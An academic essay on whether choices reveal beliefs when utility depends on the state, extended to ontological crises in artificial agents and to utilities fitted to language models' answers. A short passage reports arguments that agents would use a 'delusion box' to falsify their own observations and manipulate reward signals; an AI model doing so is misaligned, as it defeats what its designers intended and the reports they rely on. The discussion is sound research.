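Suppose an agent's *p* gives probability 0.5 to staying well and 0.5 to falling ill, and *u* equals the amount of money she has. If *q* gives these outcomes probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then *v* multiplies *u* by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 if she is well and by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 if she is ill. Without insurance she ends up with 100 if well and 20 if ill; with insurance she has 70 and 60.

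| Description | Act | Utility if well | Utility if ill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = (0.5, 0.5) | No insurance | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| *p* = (0.5, 0.5) | Insurance | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| *q* = (0.8, 0.2) | No insurance | 62.5 | 50 | 60 |
| *q* = (0.8, 0.2) | Insurance | 43.75 | 150 | 65 |

In the first description, she thinks she has an even chance of falling ill, and a pound is worth the same to her whether she is ill or well. In the second, she thinks the chance is one in five, and a pound is worth four times as much to her when she is ill. She buys the insurance under both, and no other choice between acts would distinguish the two descriptions.

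The second description is compatible with Savage's postulates P3 and P4. These postulates are meant to keep the agent's ranking of consequences and its bets steady across states. However, they constrain only preferences, which are the same under both descriptions. They guarantee that a state-independent representation exists, but not that it is the correct one. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independence a convention with no implications for choice. Ramsey's method doesn't solve the problem either, because it relies on an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli points out that assuming such an event exists amounts to assuming the problem away.

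If utility can depend on the state, an agent's choices do very little to fix its probabilities. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) observes that one could assign the same probabilities, such as equal ones for all states, to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently the agents behave. Where one representation gives a state probability zero, another can make that state likely, provided its utility function gives every consequence in that state the same value. For example, an agent that thinks a flood is impossible can make the same choices as one that thinks a flood is likely but would not care about anything after it.

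Choices still determine the products *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*), up to the usual choice of scale. They also determine how the agent orders consequences within any state it does not treat as null, and the ratios of utility differences there, because the construction multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same factor. Baccelli remarks that most decision theorists ask no more than this of a measure of utility, so he concludes that choices largely identify desires but leave beliefs almost wholly unidentified. This is fair if one asks only what an agent wants in given circumstances. But choices do not determine whether the agent values something as much in one state as in another, and anyone who claims that an agent kept its values while its picture of the world changed has to answer that question too.

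### Mr Smith's bets

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in private letters, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published. Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) develops Aumann's example. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out from the bets he would take. If he values money differently depending on whether she lives, his bets can fail in several ways to reveal what he believes.

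Suppose that his wife's death would make him more cautious, so that an amount *x* has utility *x* if she lives and √*x* if she dies. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 in which she lives than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, since the figures are 0.9 and 1.5. This reversal violates P4, so the theorist can at least detect the problem from his choices. The theorist could also detect it if grief made money a burden to him, because he would then rather bet on a contradiction than on his wife's death, which violates P3.

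Two other reactions would make his bets misleading without any sign that something was wrong. If he would be so devastated that nothing mattered to him, he would never stake anything on her death, and we would conclude from Savage's method that he thinks it impossible. If he would merely enjoy everything half as much, a dollar won after her death would be worth half a dollar won after her recovery. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but his bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates and yield a probability of 2/3 that she will live, and Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because of that number.

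Savage replied that the consequences were badly described. Mr Smith faces the prospect of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just $50. With each state written into the consequences, utility can depend on the consequence alone. Baccelli objects that the new set of acts contains infinitely many impossible ones, such as the constant act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when it has failed. The move also makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, though a person's preferences were supposed to be able to violate P3 and P4. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes Savage as telling Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

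### What counts as constant

Savage's theorem treats a constant act as having the same utility in every state, so deciding which acts are constant also determines how values compare across states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated this with an example about currencies, and Baccelli gives a version with two exchange rates.

Suppose a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 only in the first case and a bet that pays $10 only in the second, and in each case its utility is proportional to money. If we count "$10 whatever happens" as a constant act, we must conclude that the agent assigns each exchange rate a probability of 1/2.

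But $10 is only 5 euros at the second rate, so the same agent is indifferent between 10 euros at the first rate and 5 euros at the second. If "10 euros whatever happens" is the constant act, the probabilities must satisfy 10 × *q*₁ = 5 × *q*₂, which makes them 1/3 and 2/3. Choosing a currency fixes the probabilities uniquely. The utilities also depend on this choice. On the dollar description, a euro is worth twice as much to the agent at the second rate as at the first, and on the euro description, a dollar is worth half as much.

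All other bets also fit both descriptions. For example, a bet that pays $12 at the first rate has an expected utility of 6 in dollars, and a bet that pays $10 at the second has an expected utility of 5. In euros the figures are 4 and 3⅓, so the first bet is better by the same proportion.

Savage met a form of this difficulty in his discussion of "small worlds". Since nobody lists every relevant feature of the world before deciding, people work with a small world. Each of its states lumps together many states of the larger "grand world", and its consequences are really acts in that larger world, since what they lead to depends on matters left out of the model. For example, ten dollars is a consequence in a model of currency bets, but in a fuller model it is an act that buys two meals at one exchange rate and one meal at the other.

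Suppose the agent only wants meals, which cost 5 euros each, and its grand-world probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. A theorist who models its bets in dollars will find probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. The theorist cannot detect the mistake from within the small world, because the agent's preferences there satisfy the postulates. Savage called a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm. He thought the danger of being misled by one was remote, but admitted that he could not supply a workable test. Moving to a larger world does not provide a test either. If meals are the consequences, someone still has to decide whether a meal is worth the same at both exchange rates, and the *p*/*q* construction applies to meals as it did to dollars.

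### Ana's jars

A change of ontology can change which acts look constant. Ana, who had never heard of microbes, counted her water in jars. Suppose she was indifferent between winning ten jars of clear water in a wet year and winning ten in a dry year, and that twenty jars were worth twice as much to her as ten in either kind of year. A theorist who treats "ten jars, wet or dry" as a constant act concludes that she considered the two kinds of year equally likely.

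Then Ana learns about microbes. In a wet year they get into the wells, and making the water safe wastes half of it, so a jar of clear water yields half a jar of safe water. Suppose she still makes exactly the same bets. If the same jar still counts as the same consequence in either year, the fitted probabilities stay at 1/2 and 1/2. If the same amount of safe water now counts as the same consequence instead, Ana is indifferent between five jars of safe water in a wet year and ten in a dry one. The fitted probability of a wet year then rises to 2/3, and a jar from the well has half as much utility in a wet year as in a dry one.

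Both descriptions are consistent with what she knows about microbes and with her wanting only safe water. On the first, safe water is worth twice as much to her in a wet year, perhaps because more people around her are sick. On the second, it is worth the same in any year, but she expects more rain. The only certain change is in the unit the theorist uses to count water. Her dispositions to choose between these bets are the same, so they don't show that her utility for a jar or her beliefs about the weather have changed.

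This freedom has limits. If Ana can choose between a safe jar and an infected one *in the same year*, her choice shows which she wants, whatever we count as constant. Her utility of 0.7 for slightly cloudy water does not depend on what we count as constant either, because it came from a gamble with stated chances, not from a comparison between wet and dry years.

### Remedies and their costs

One response is to stop trying to separate probability from utility and work only with their products, as several decision theorists have done. These products are enough to predict many of an agent's choices. Baccelli rejects this response because it gives up on finding out what people believe.

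In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed asking agents for hypothetical preferences, meaning what they would prefer if the states had specified probabilities, so that the agents' own beliefs don't affect the answer. Baccelli reports a proof that preferences under a single set of specified probabilities are not enough, so he uses a stronger version by Karni and Schmeidler. In this version, the agent ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and the probability of success can differ between lotteries.

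Suppose the Mr Smith who would enjoy everything half as much without his wife is offered a large prize. Let "she dies, no prize" have utility 0 and "she lives, no prize" have utility 100. Suppose he is indifferent between "she dies, prize" and a gamble with a 12.5 per cent chance of "she lives, no prize" and "she dies, no prize" otherwise. The prize is then worth 12.5 to him if she dies. Suppose he is also indifferent between "she lives, no prize" and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of "she lives, prize" and "she dies, no prize" otherwise. "She lives, prize" must then have utility 100 / 0.8 = 125, so the prize adds 25 if she lives. We know from his ordinary bets that he values a prize paid if she lives twice as much as the same prize paid if she dies. Because the prize itself is worth twice as much to him if she lives, that accounts for the whole difference, so he must think the two outcomes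 equally likely.

Using hypothetical preferences works, but Mr Smith can never act on some of them. The first compares an option in which his wife certainly dies with one in which she might live. He chooses with whatever beliefs he has about the operation, and can't choose between two sets of beliefs. Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices between possible options, whereas Savage's redescription introduced options that were themselves impossible. If his wife's death would devastate Mr Smith, hypothetical preferences can show that he wouldn't care about money afterwards, as opposed to thinking her death impossible, but they can't show how likely he thinks it is.

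Drèze saw that moral hazard, the agent's power to influence which state comes about, could help supply the missing information. For example, an archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target can miss on purpose. Economists usually try to keep moral hazard out of experiments on belief because it makes the evidence harder to interpret.

Suppose an agent's efforts give two states probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 when it holds act *f*, but 0.8 and 0.2 when it holds act *g*. Multiplying the utilities in the two states by *a* and *b* requires dividing the probabilities by the same factors, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. For *f*, 0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b* must equal 1, which holds for *a* = 0.625 and *b* = 2.5, as in the insurance example. But for *g*, 0.8/*a* + 0.2/*b* must also equal 1, and only *a* = *b* = 1 satisfies both equations. Baccelli proves more generally that no other rescaling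 works if the agent's acts produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

His proof relies on the assumptions that exerting influence reduces the agent's utility by the same amount under every act, and that utility varies with the state in the same way under every act. Neither assumption is easy to check. Mr Smith also has no influence to exert, because he is not performing the operation.

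Other proposals, several of which Tsakas reviews, rely on auxiliary experiments. Karni's method raises the stakes until they outweigh the agent's interest in the state, which requires very large or imaginary payments. Lu's method requires many choices made after independent signals, so it can't be used for a one-off event such as an operation or an election.

Tsakas's own method needs less data. He replaces the Smiths with a man paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and asks how likely the man's wife thinks he is to recover. Suppose the man joins a drug trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received. Her bets on whether he received the drug, conditional on recovery or on continued paralysis, should therefore reveal her beliefs without interference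 from her love for him.

Suppose these bets show that she assigns a probability of 0.8 to his having got the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he does not. If *r* is her overall probability of recovery, then 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) must equal 0.5, the known probability that he got the drug, so *r* = 0.25. Her probability that he got the placebo and recovered is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The placebo has probability 0.5, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

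This method is elegant, but it still depends on an assumption about values. Choices cannot confirm that the wife has no stake in the drug once she knows his condition, that the placebo leaves her opinion unchanged, or that she accepts the 50 per cent. Tsakas acknowledges this and compares his proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, where a researcher replaces one untestable assumption with another that is easier to defend. The replacement does seem easier to defend in the drug case, but it seems harder to defend for an agent whose ontology has just changed, because that agent may not yet have settled what it has a stake in.

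Another way around the problem requires an agent who does not maximise expected utility. Mononen imagines a buyer of health insurance who is so uncertain about her chances of injury that she judges a policy by the worse of its two outcomes. She starts with 100, can buy any amount of cover, and chooses the amount that leaves her with 150 if injured and 90 if not. These two outcomes must be equally good for her, because otherwise she could have improved the worse one by buying more or less cover. Her purchase therefore reveals how her values compare across states, which a Savage agent's purchase never does. Mononen shows that, for a broad family of models like this, choices identify both probabilities and state-dependent utilities if the agent is uncertain about the relative likelihood of any two states. He calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

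### Preferences beyond choices

In 2015, Baccelli claimed that the problem of state-dependent utility has no complete solution without preferences that go beyond choices, at least for an agent with no influence over the relevant events. The clearest example is the husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died. He makes the same choices as a man with state-independent utility and different beliefs, so more choices of the same kind can't distinguish the two. In Karni and Schmeidler's framework, even saying that his utility is state-independent means that he is indifferent between having a given sum with his wife alive and having it with her dead. He could never express that indifference by choosing.

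Baccelli's 2019 paper retracts part of this. Models in which an agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each act by the least favourable ones have the same mathematical form as Drèze's, because which probabilities are least favourable depends on the act. The algebra that gave two equations for *a* and *b* then works even for an agent who cannot influence events. Baccelli therefore rejects two views he finds in the literature: that every model of belief is equally exposed to the problem, and that only moral hazard can solve it.

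He does not think this makes the problem less serious. The solution still assumes that the way utility depends on the state is the same for every act. The probabilities in these models may also mix what the agent believes with how much it dislikes uncertainty. And the problem still cannot be solved from choices if the agent maximises expected utility and cannot influence events. The 2015 claim therefore still holds for exactly the agents that Savage and most of his successors regard as rational.

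A constructivist who takes preferences to be patterns of choice can accept this, since on that view there is no further fact about whether *p* with *u* or *q* with *v* describes the agent. When Ana's fitted utility for a jar falls by half, nothing about Ana has changed. But the constructivist can't then simply advise her to keep her old utilities. That advice has no definite content until someone specifies whether to hold the utility of jars or of safe water constant, and her old preferences do not determine which.

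A constructivist who takes preferences to be judgements can use comparisons that no choice could express. Mr Smith, for example, can judge one combination of money and his wife's fate better than another. Such comparisons can fix utilities across states, so Baccelli's argument counts against inferring everything from choices, but not against treating utility as a summary of preferences. Ana would still have to make these judgements, though, and she may not yet have made any about safe water in wet and dry years.

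Realists, including structural realists in Elliott's sense, hold that *p* with *u* and *q* with *v* describe different people. Mrs Smith's question shows why the difference might matter to someone. She needs to know what her husband believes about the operation, but his bets fit a probability of 1/2 as well as they fit 2/3. Tsakas also assumes that an actual belief exists, although he notes that his analysis still works if belief is only a parameter of the model.

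The realist therefore thinks there is an answer to whether Ana has come to expect more rain or has always cared more about water in wet years. Her bets do not show which is true, and a realist who looks for other evidence may find that she never had a view about how much safe water in a wet year was worth.

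## Utility stored in an agent and utility fitted to its choices

A programmer can look inside a machine in a way that nobody can look inside Ana to see what she values. If someone writes a utility function into a program, and the program uses it to select every action, the realist reading is true of that program by construction. Language models have no utility function written into them, but researchers have fitted utility functions to their answers. Whether the fitted functions describe anything inside the models is an empirical question.

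### Translating a written function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers have assigned utilities to the states of a model they understand. The agent then adopts a better model, in which its goal may not be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Defining utility over the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

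His method works for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations but different states.

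The translation uses a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

*U*′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · *U*(old state).

In effect, the agent values a new state as it would value a lottery over old ones.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into old states, apply an action in the old model and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*. When one model is certain of an event and the other gives it probability *p*, this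 is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect match and infinite if *p* is zero. He picks the maps that minimise

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

(The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow. This version follows his description in words.)

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a program that starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the second column below. The third column shows the goal he considered, and the last shows what the same map does for an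 agent that values each square one unit more than the square to its left.

| New square | Old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each square counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc adds that translating from either model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting square. This is fairly accurate when starting from the old model, where each middle square returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. It is much less accurate when starting from the new model, where the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

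In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. In a forum thread about the paper, one commenter asks why he chose an asymmetric measure of mismatch. Another calls the search for an algorithm premature while the philosophical problems remain open.

### What the map preserves

Averaging can produce a function that the agent would probably not want. Suppose an agent values every step to the right and believes there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, but then learns that there are a hundred. If φ sends each new position to only one old position, positions 40 to 49 all get a utility of 4. The agent gains nothing by walking from 40 to 49, then gains a whole unit with the next step. This resembles the distortion in digital signals called aliasing. De Blanc's maps can smooth such jumps because they can spread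 a new state over several old ones, as with the third square. But they do so only where this improves the match between the two models, regardless of whether the agent would want a smooth function.

An average also can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. The cook's old utilities for omelets ran from 0 to 1, so the translation can't give a soufflé a utility of 2 or −1, though the axioms allowed both.

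The more serious difficulty is that the criterion for choosing φ does not depend on *U*. It preserves how states behave and how they look, whether or not the agent valued them for either. For example, suppose Ana's old model has only four states: she has clear water, has foul water, is well, or is ill. Her only action is to drink. Drinking clear water makes her well, drinking foul water makes her ill, and once she is well or ill, she stays that way. She can see which state she is in. Having clear water and being well each have a utility of 1, while having foul water and being ill each have a utility of 0.

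Her new model has a fifth state, infected clear water, which looks like ordinary clear water but makes her ill. The other states have exact counterparts in the old model, so only this one's translation is in doubt. Suppose φ maps infected water to the old clear-water state with probability *p*, and otherwise to one of the old states that lead to illness. The translated model then gives a clear look probability *p* and illness probability 1 − *p*. Since the new model gives both outcomes probability 1, the total mismatch is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. Infected water therefore gets a utility of 0.5.

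If Ana had wanted water that looks clear, the right value would have been 1. If she had wanted water that would keep her well, it would have been 0. The procedure gives 0.5 in both cases. Now suppose she can also cook with the water, with the same effects on her health. The criterion adds a term for each action, so the mismatch becomes −ln *p* − 2 ln(1 − *p*), and the best *p* falls to 1/3. The value of infected water falls with it, though what Ana wants from water has not changed. (She would still have a reason not to drink it, since illness keeps its utility of 0.)

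Even a stored utility function is incomplete. The numbers 1 and 0 are inside the agent and produce its choices, but whoever wrote them down did not record what they were for.

### Utility written as a description

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes storing something closer to that missing information. His agent has to learn its model of the world, so its designers can't assign utilities to the model's states in advance. Instead, they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which might include John Smith's name, address and photograph. An algorithm then looks for structures in the learned model that match the specification, and the agent computes utility from those structures.

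Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter their own observations, because they could then score well whatever happened outside. In Hibbard's first example, the environment consists of three on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores 1 when its action matches the variable it can't observe. At first it has no model, so it has nothing to match to this description. During training, it sees the two visible variables run through a cycle of seven configurations. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, so there must be a third that carries memory of the cycle. Once the agent adds this variable to its model, the algorithm can match the description to it. The agent then has a reason to avoid the delusion box, since false observations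 would make it worse at guessing the hidden variable.

Unlike a table of numbers, a description can apply to states that nobody listed in advance. If Ana's utility function contained the phrase "water that does not make people ill", infected water would get 0 as soon as she learned what microbes do. If it contained pictures of clear water, infected water would get 1. Either would determine the utility of infected water, which de Blanc's procedure set between 0 and 1.

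Hibbard acknowledges that the agent may find no unobserved variable that matches the specification, or may find several. The agent then either fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match. The specification may also come to match a different structure as the agent learns more. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work, though matching is most of the difficulty when an ontology changes. For example, an agent may learn that "health" covers several conditions that can occur separately. It then needs a rule for choosing between them or weighing them, and the meaning of the word may not determine that rule.

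### Agents that never abandon their ontology

One could object that a well-built agent would never face this problem. Suppose its prior probabilities and its utility function cover the same set of hypotheses. Evidence can then only move probability among these hypotheses. If the set is rich enough, the agent will find a model of its observations there, and if not, the agent will become more and more confused. Either way, its utility function still applies. On this view, the crisis de Blanc describes arises only because his agent accepts a model that its utility function was never meant to cover.

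The corridor illustrates both cases. An agent that considers only four squares possible, but allows that a step occasionally fails, concludes that a step failed each time it crosses the five-square corridor. That explanation becomes less plausible with each crossing, but the agent still knows what it wants. An agent that considered corridors of every length from the start learns that this one has five squares.

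The objection holds for such agents, but the second agent needs a utility function that already covers corridors of every length, and someone has to supply it. De Blanc suggests that in practice a programmer would write utilities for one ontology and have them translated into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent then has a complete utility function and never faces a crisis, because its designers have already dealt with the problem, well or badly. The first agent avoids translation but may stop doing what its designers intended. If Ana's model could only describe water as clean or dirty by how it looks, she would treat illness from clear water as bad luck and go on drinking it.

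### Fitting a utility function to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the preferences of language models form a coherent order. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

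To turn the answers into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

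The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the hiring committee's. The fitted utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes in larger models. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

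These results show that the answers nearly satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem. A constructivist can accept all of these results. Mazeika and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that "genuine internal utilities" have emerged, but a good fit is not enough to establish this.

The fit also relies on some interpretation. When the models had no firm preference, they often gave the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues read this as expressing indifference, since averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities predict other choices better. This is good evidence that such answers carry no information about the outcomes. It doesn't show that the model weighed the two outcomes and found them equal, because a model that hadn't compared them could answer the same way.

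### Evidence from inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. In larger models, a probe that read the activations for a single outcome predicted preferences almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the ranking, but they also contain much information that has no effect on a given choice. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

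Intervening on the activations is a better test. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how strongly Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B prefer various tasks. The experiments tested whether the probe's output changes when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and whether shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes which tasks the model picks. The paper concludes that this direction is an evaluative representation. Such evidence directly supports the realist, because it concerns a cause of choices that researchers can locate and alter without changing the options.

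If utilities are causes, one might expect them to affect behaviour other than choices between options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effects in seven models. They fitted utilities to pairwise choices, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was selected as the best. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly but not others. Language-model judges, which could not see the promised outcome, compared the results.

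The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out the possibility that the models were already writing as well as they could, as an agent that doesn't mind effort would for any prize. When they urged the models to try hard, the win rate rose to 76.8 per cent. The models might also have ignored or disbelieved the promised outcome, although they didn't ignore such promises altogether, since a promise to fund something harmful lowered the quality of their work. The differences in utility might also have been too small to matter, since three of the four sets of outcomes consisted entirely of lives saved.

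The fitted utilities also predict some choices they were not fitted to. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares utilities fitted to direct questions with choices in the final round of games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The choices differed from those the utilities predicted, most consistently in how much money the model won for itself.

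The fitted utilities describe a real pattern in the models' choices, and part of that pattern may have an internal cause. A behaviourist can easily accept the null result on effort, because on that view utility is only meant to summarise choices. A realist has to say that whatever produces the choices doesn't motivate these models the way desires motivate a person.

### One utility function or several

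Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them or placed them after long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the purpose of the choice. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

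The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. These ratios depend on the choice of zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues set at "no change", and become erratic for outcomes close to it. Changes in rank don't depend on the zero point. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the group, was also the most sensitive to context, so greater capability does not seem to bring a single fixed set of values.

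There are at least two explanations. The model's values may change with its task, or it may keep the same values but guess that a Reddit post calls for different answers. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not try to separate the two. Mr Smith's case was similar, because his bets fitted two combinations of belief and value. A constructivist need not choose between the explanations, and can give the model either a separate utility function for each context or a single function over pairs of outcome and context. For a realist, the explanations describe different models, and only evidence from inside the model could show which is right.

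The contexts show that a function fitted in one setting can mispredict choices in another even when the outcomes stay the same. Choices involving new outcomes are harder still to predict. Zhou and Ackerman predicted held-out choices, but these were new pairings of outcomes already in the fit. A table of fitted utilities has no entry for an outcome left out of the fit. A probe does better because it gives a number for any task the model can read, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports tests on tasks not used to train the probe. But the model already had the concepts it needed to understand those tasks. To test a case like Ana's, researchers would have to fit a probe before the model acquires a concept, teach the model the concept, and then see whether the old probe predicts its new choices. If it did, something that existed before the change would have helped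 to determine the extension, as the realist claims.

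## The argument that only the extension of choice is at stake

A constructivist can reply to the realist that nothing inside an agent has to settle in advance how its preferences extend to new options. On the representational reading, an agent that changes its ontology has no inner quantity to translate. It has an order over some options, and sooner or later it will choose among others. Spelled out, the reply is this argument:

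1. An agent's utility function only summarises its preference order over a set of options.
2. An ontological crisis occurs when the utility function is undefined on new options.
3. So a crisis is a situation in which the agent's preference order does not yet cover the new options.
4. The agent has, or will have, dispositions to choose among the new options.
5. So the only question left is how the agent's dispositions to choose extend to the new options.

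If the argument works, a utility function has no correct translation, and we could answer the remaining question by watching what the agent does.

Realists reject premise 1, and constructivists about choice must accept that choices do not show whether an agent values something equally in two states. The other premises are still worth testing, because even if constructivists are right about premise 1, they could face a problem as hard as the realists'.

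Premise 2 is narrower than de Blanc's definition, under which the agent's goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. He imagines an agent taught classical physics that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then accepts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its new ontology may not mention them at all. This agent has lost the terms in which it ranked its old options, which is worse than gaining a new option it has not yet ranked.

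At the end of his paper, de Blanc suggests another way to pose the problem, which a constructivist would welcome. The agent could have a single model in which only some states have utilities, and it would have to generalise from these to the rest. He lists this among the remaining philosophical difficulties. So someone can believe in stored utilities, agree that the task is to extend them, and still think nobody knows how to do it.

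### Whether the old options survive

Premise 3 assumes that the new set of options contains the old one. This is true when the cook hears of soufflés, since omelets are still an option, but not for the temperature agent if it used to rank exact arrangements of atoms, because quantum theory has no such arrangements. An extension has to rank the surviving old options as before. If none survive, every ranking of the new options counts as an extension.

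Options can also persist under a new description. Ana ranked clear water above slightly cloudy water and slightly cloudy water above foul water. Once she knows about microbes, she can choose between clear water that contains them and cloudy water that does not. If "clear water" meant any water that looks clear, her old order already ranks the infected water higher. If it meant water that is clear and harmless, her old order does not cover infected water. We have to decide which new option is the old one before we can check whether she has kept her old preferences, and we cannot decide that from the old preferences themselves.

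Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, notices the same difficulty for rules about belief. Suppose a rule tells people to keep their old credences in proportion when they think of new possibilities. A defender could answer a counterexample by saying that the propositions have changed, so the rule does not apply. But if every change in what someone can think of produces a new set of propositions, the rule never applies.

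Some models of belief allow the old state space to contain events that the new one lacks. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2019) describes a rule that does this by fixing the relative probabilities only of events that belong to both spaces. The more the two spaces differ, the less the rule constrains the agent's new beliefs.

The best defence of premise 3 is de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024). Many philosophers think orthodox Bayesianism cannot describe someone who comes to entertain new propositions, because it would need catch-all propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of", which they consider defective. De Canson argues that this objection fails. On her "refinement view", people whose awareness grows become able to tell apart possibilities they previously lumped together. The soufflé, for instance, was always part of "some other dish", and the cook can now pick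 it out.

The view fits Ana's case fairly well, since "clear water" can still stand for a group of finer possibilities. It can also cover the temperature agent if we say that the agent still counts its old arrangements of atoms among its possibilities but now gives them zero probability, and that the quantum states were part of the catch-all. Premise 3 is then true, but it helps the constructivist little, because the agent's detailed preferences all concern things it now thinks impossible. Everything it thinks possible lies inside the catch-all, which had at most one place in the old preference ordering.

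### How many extensions consistency allows

Suppose, in the constructivist's favour, that all three of Ana's old options survive and that she keeps her ranking of them. One new option can go above all three, below all three or into either gap between them, so there are 4 possible strict rankings. A second new option can go in five places in each of these, which makes 4 × 5 = 20. If ties are allowed, there are 7 possible rankings with one new option and 57 with two. With ten new options, there are more than a billion strict rankings.

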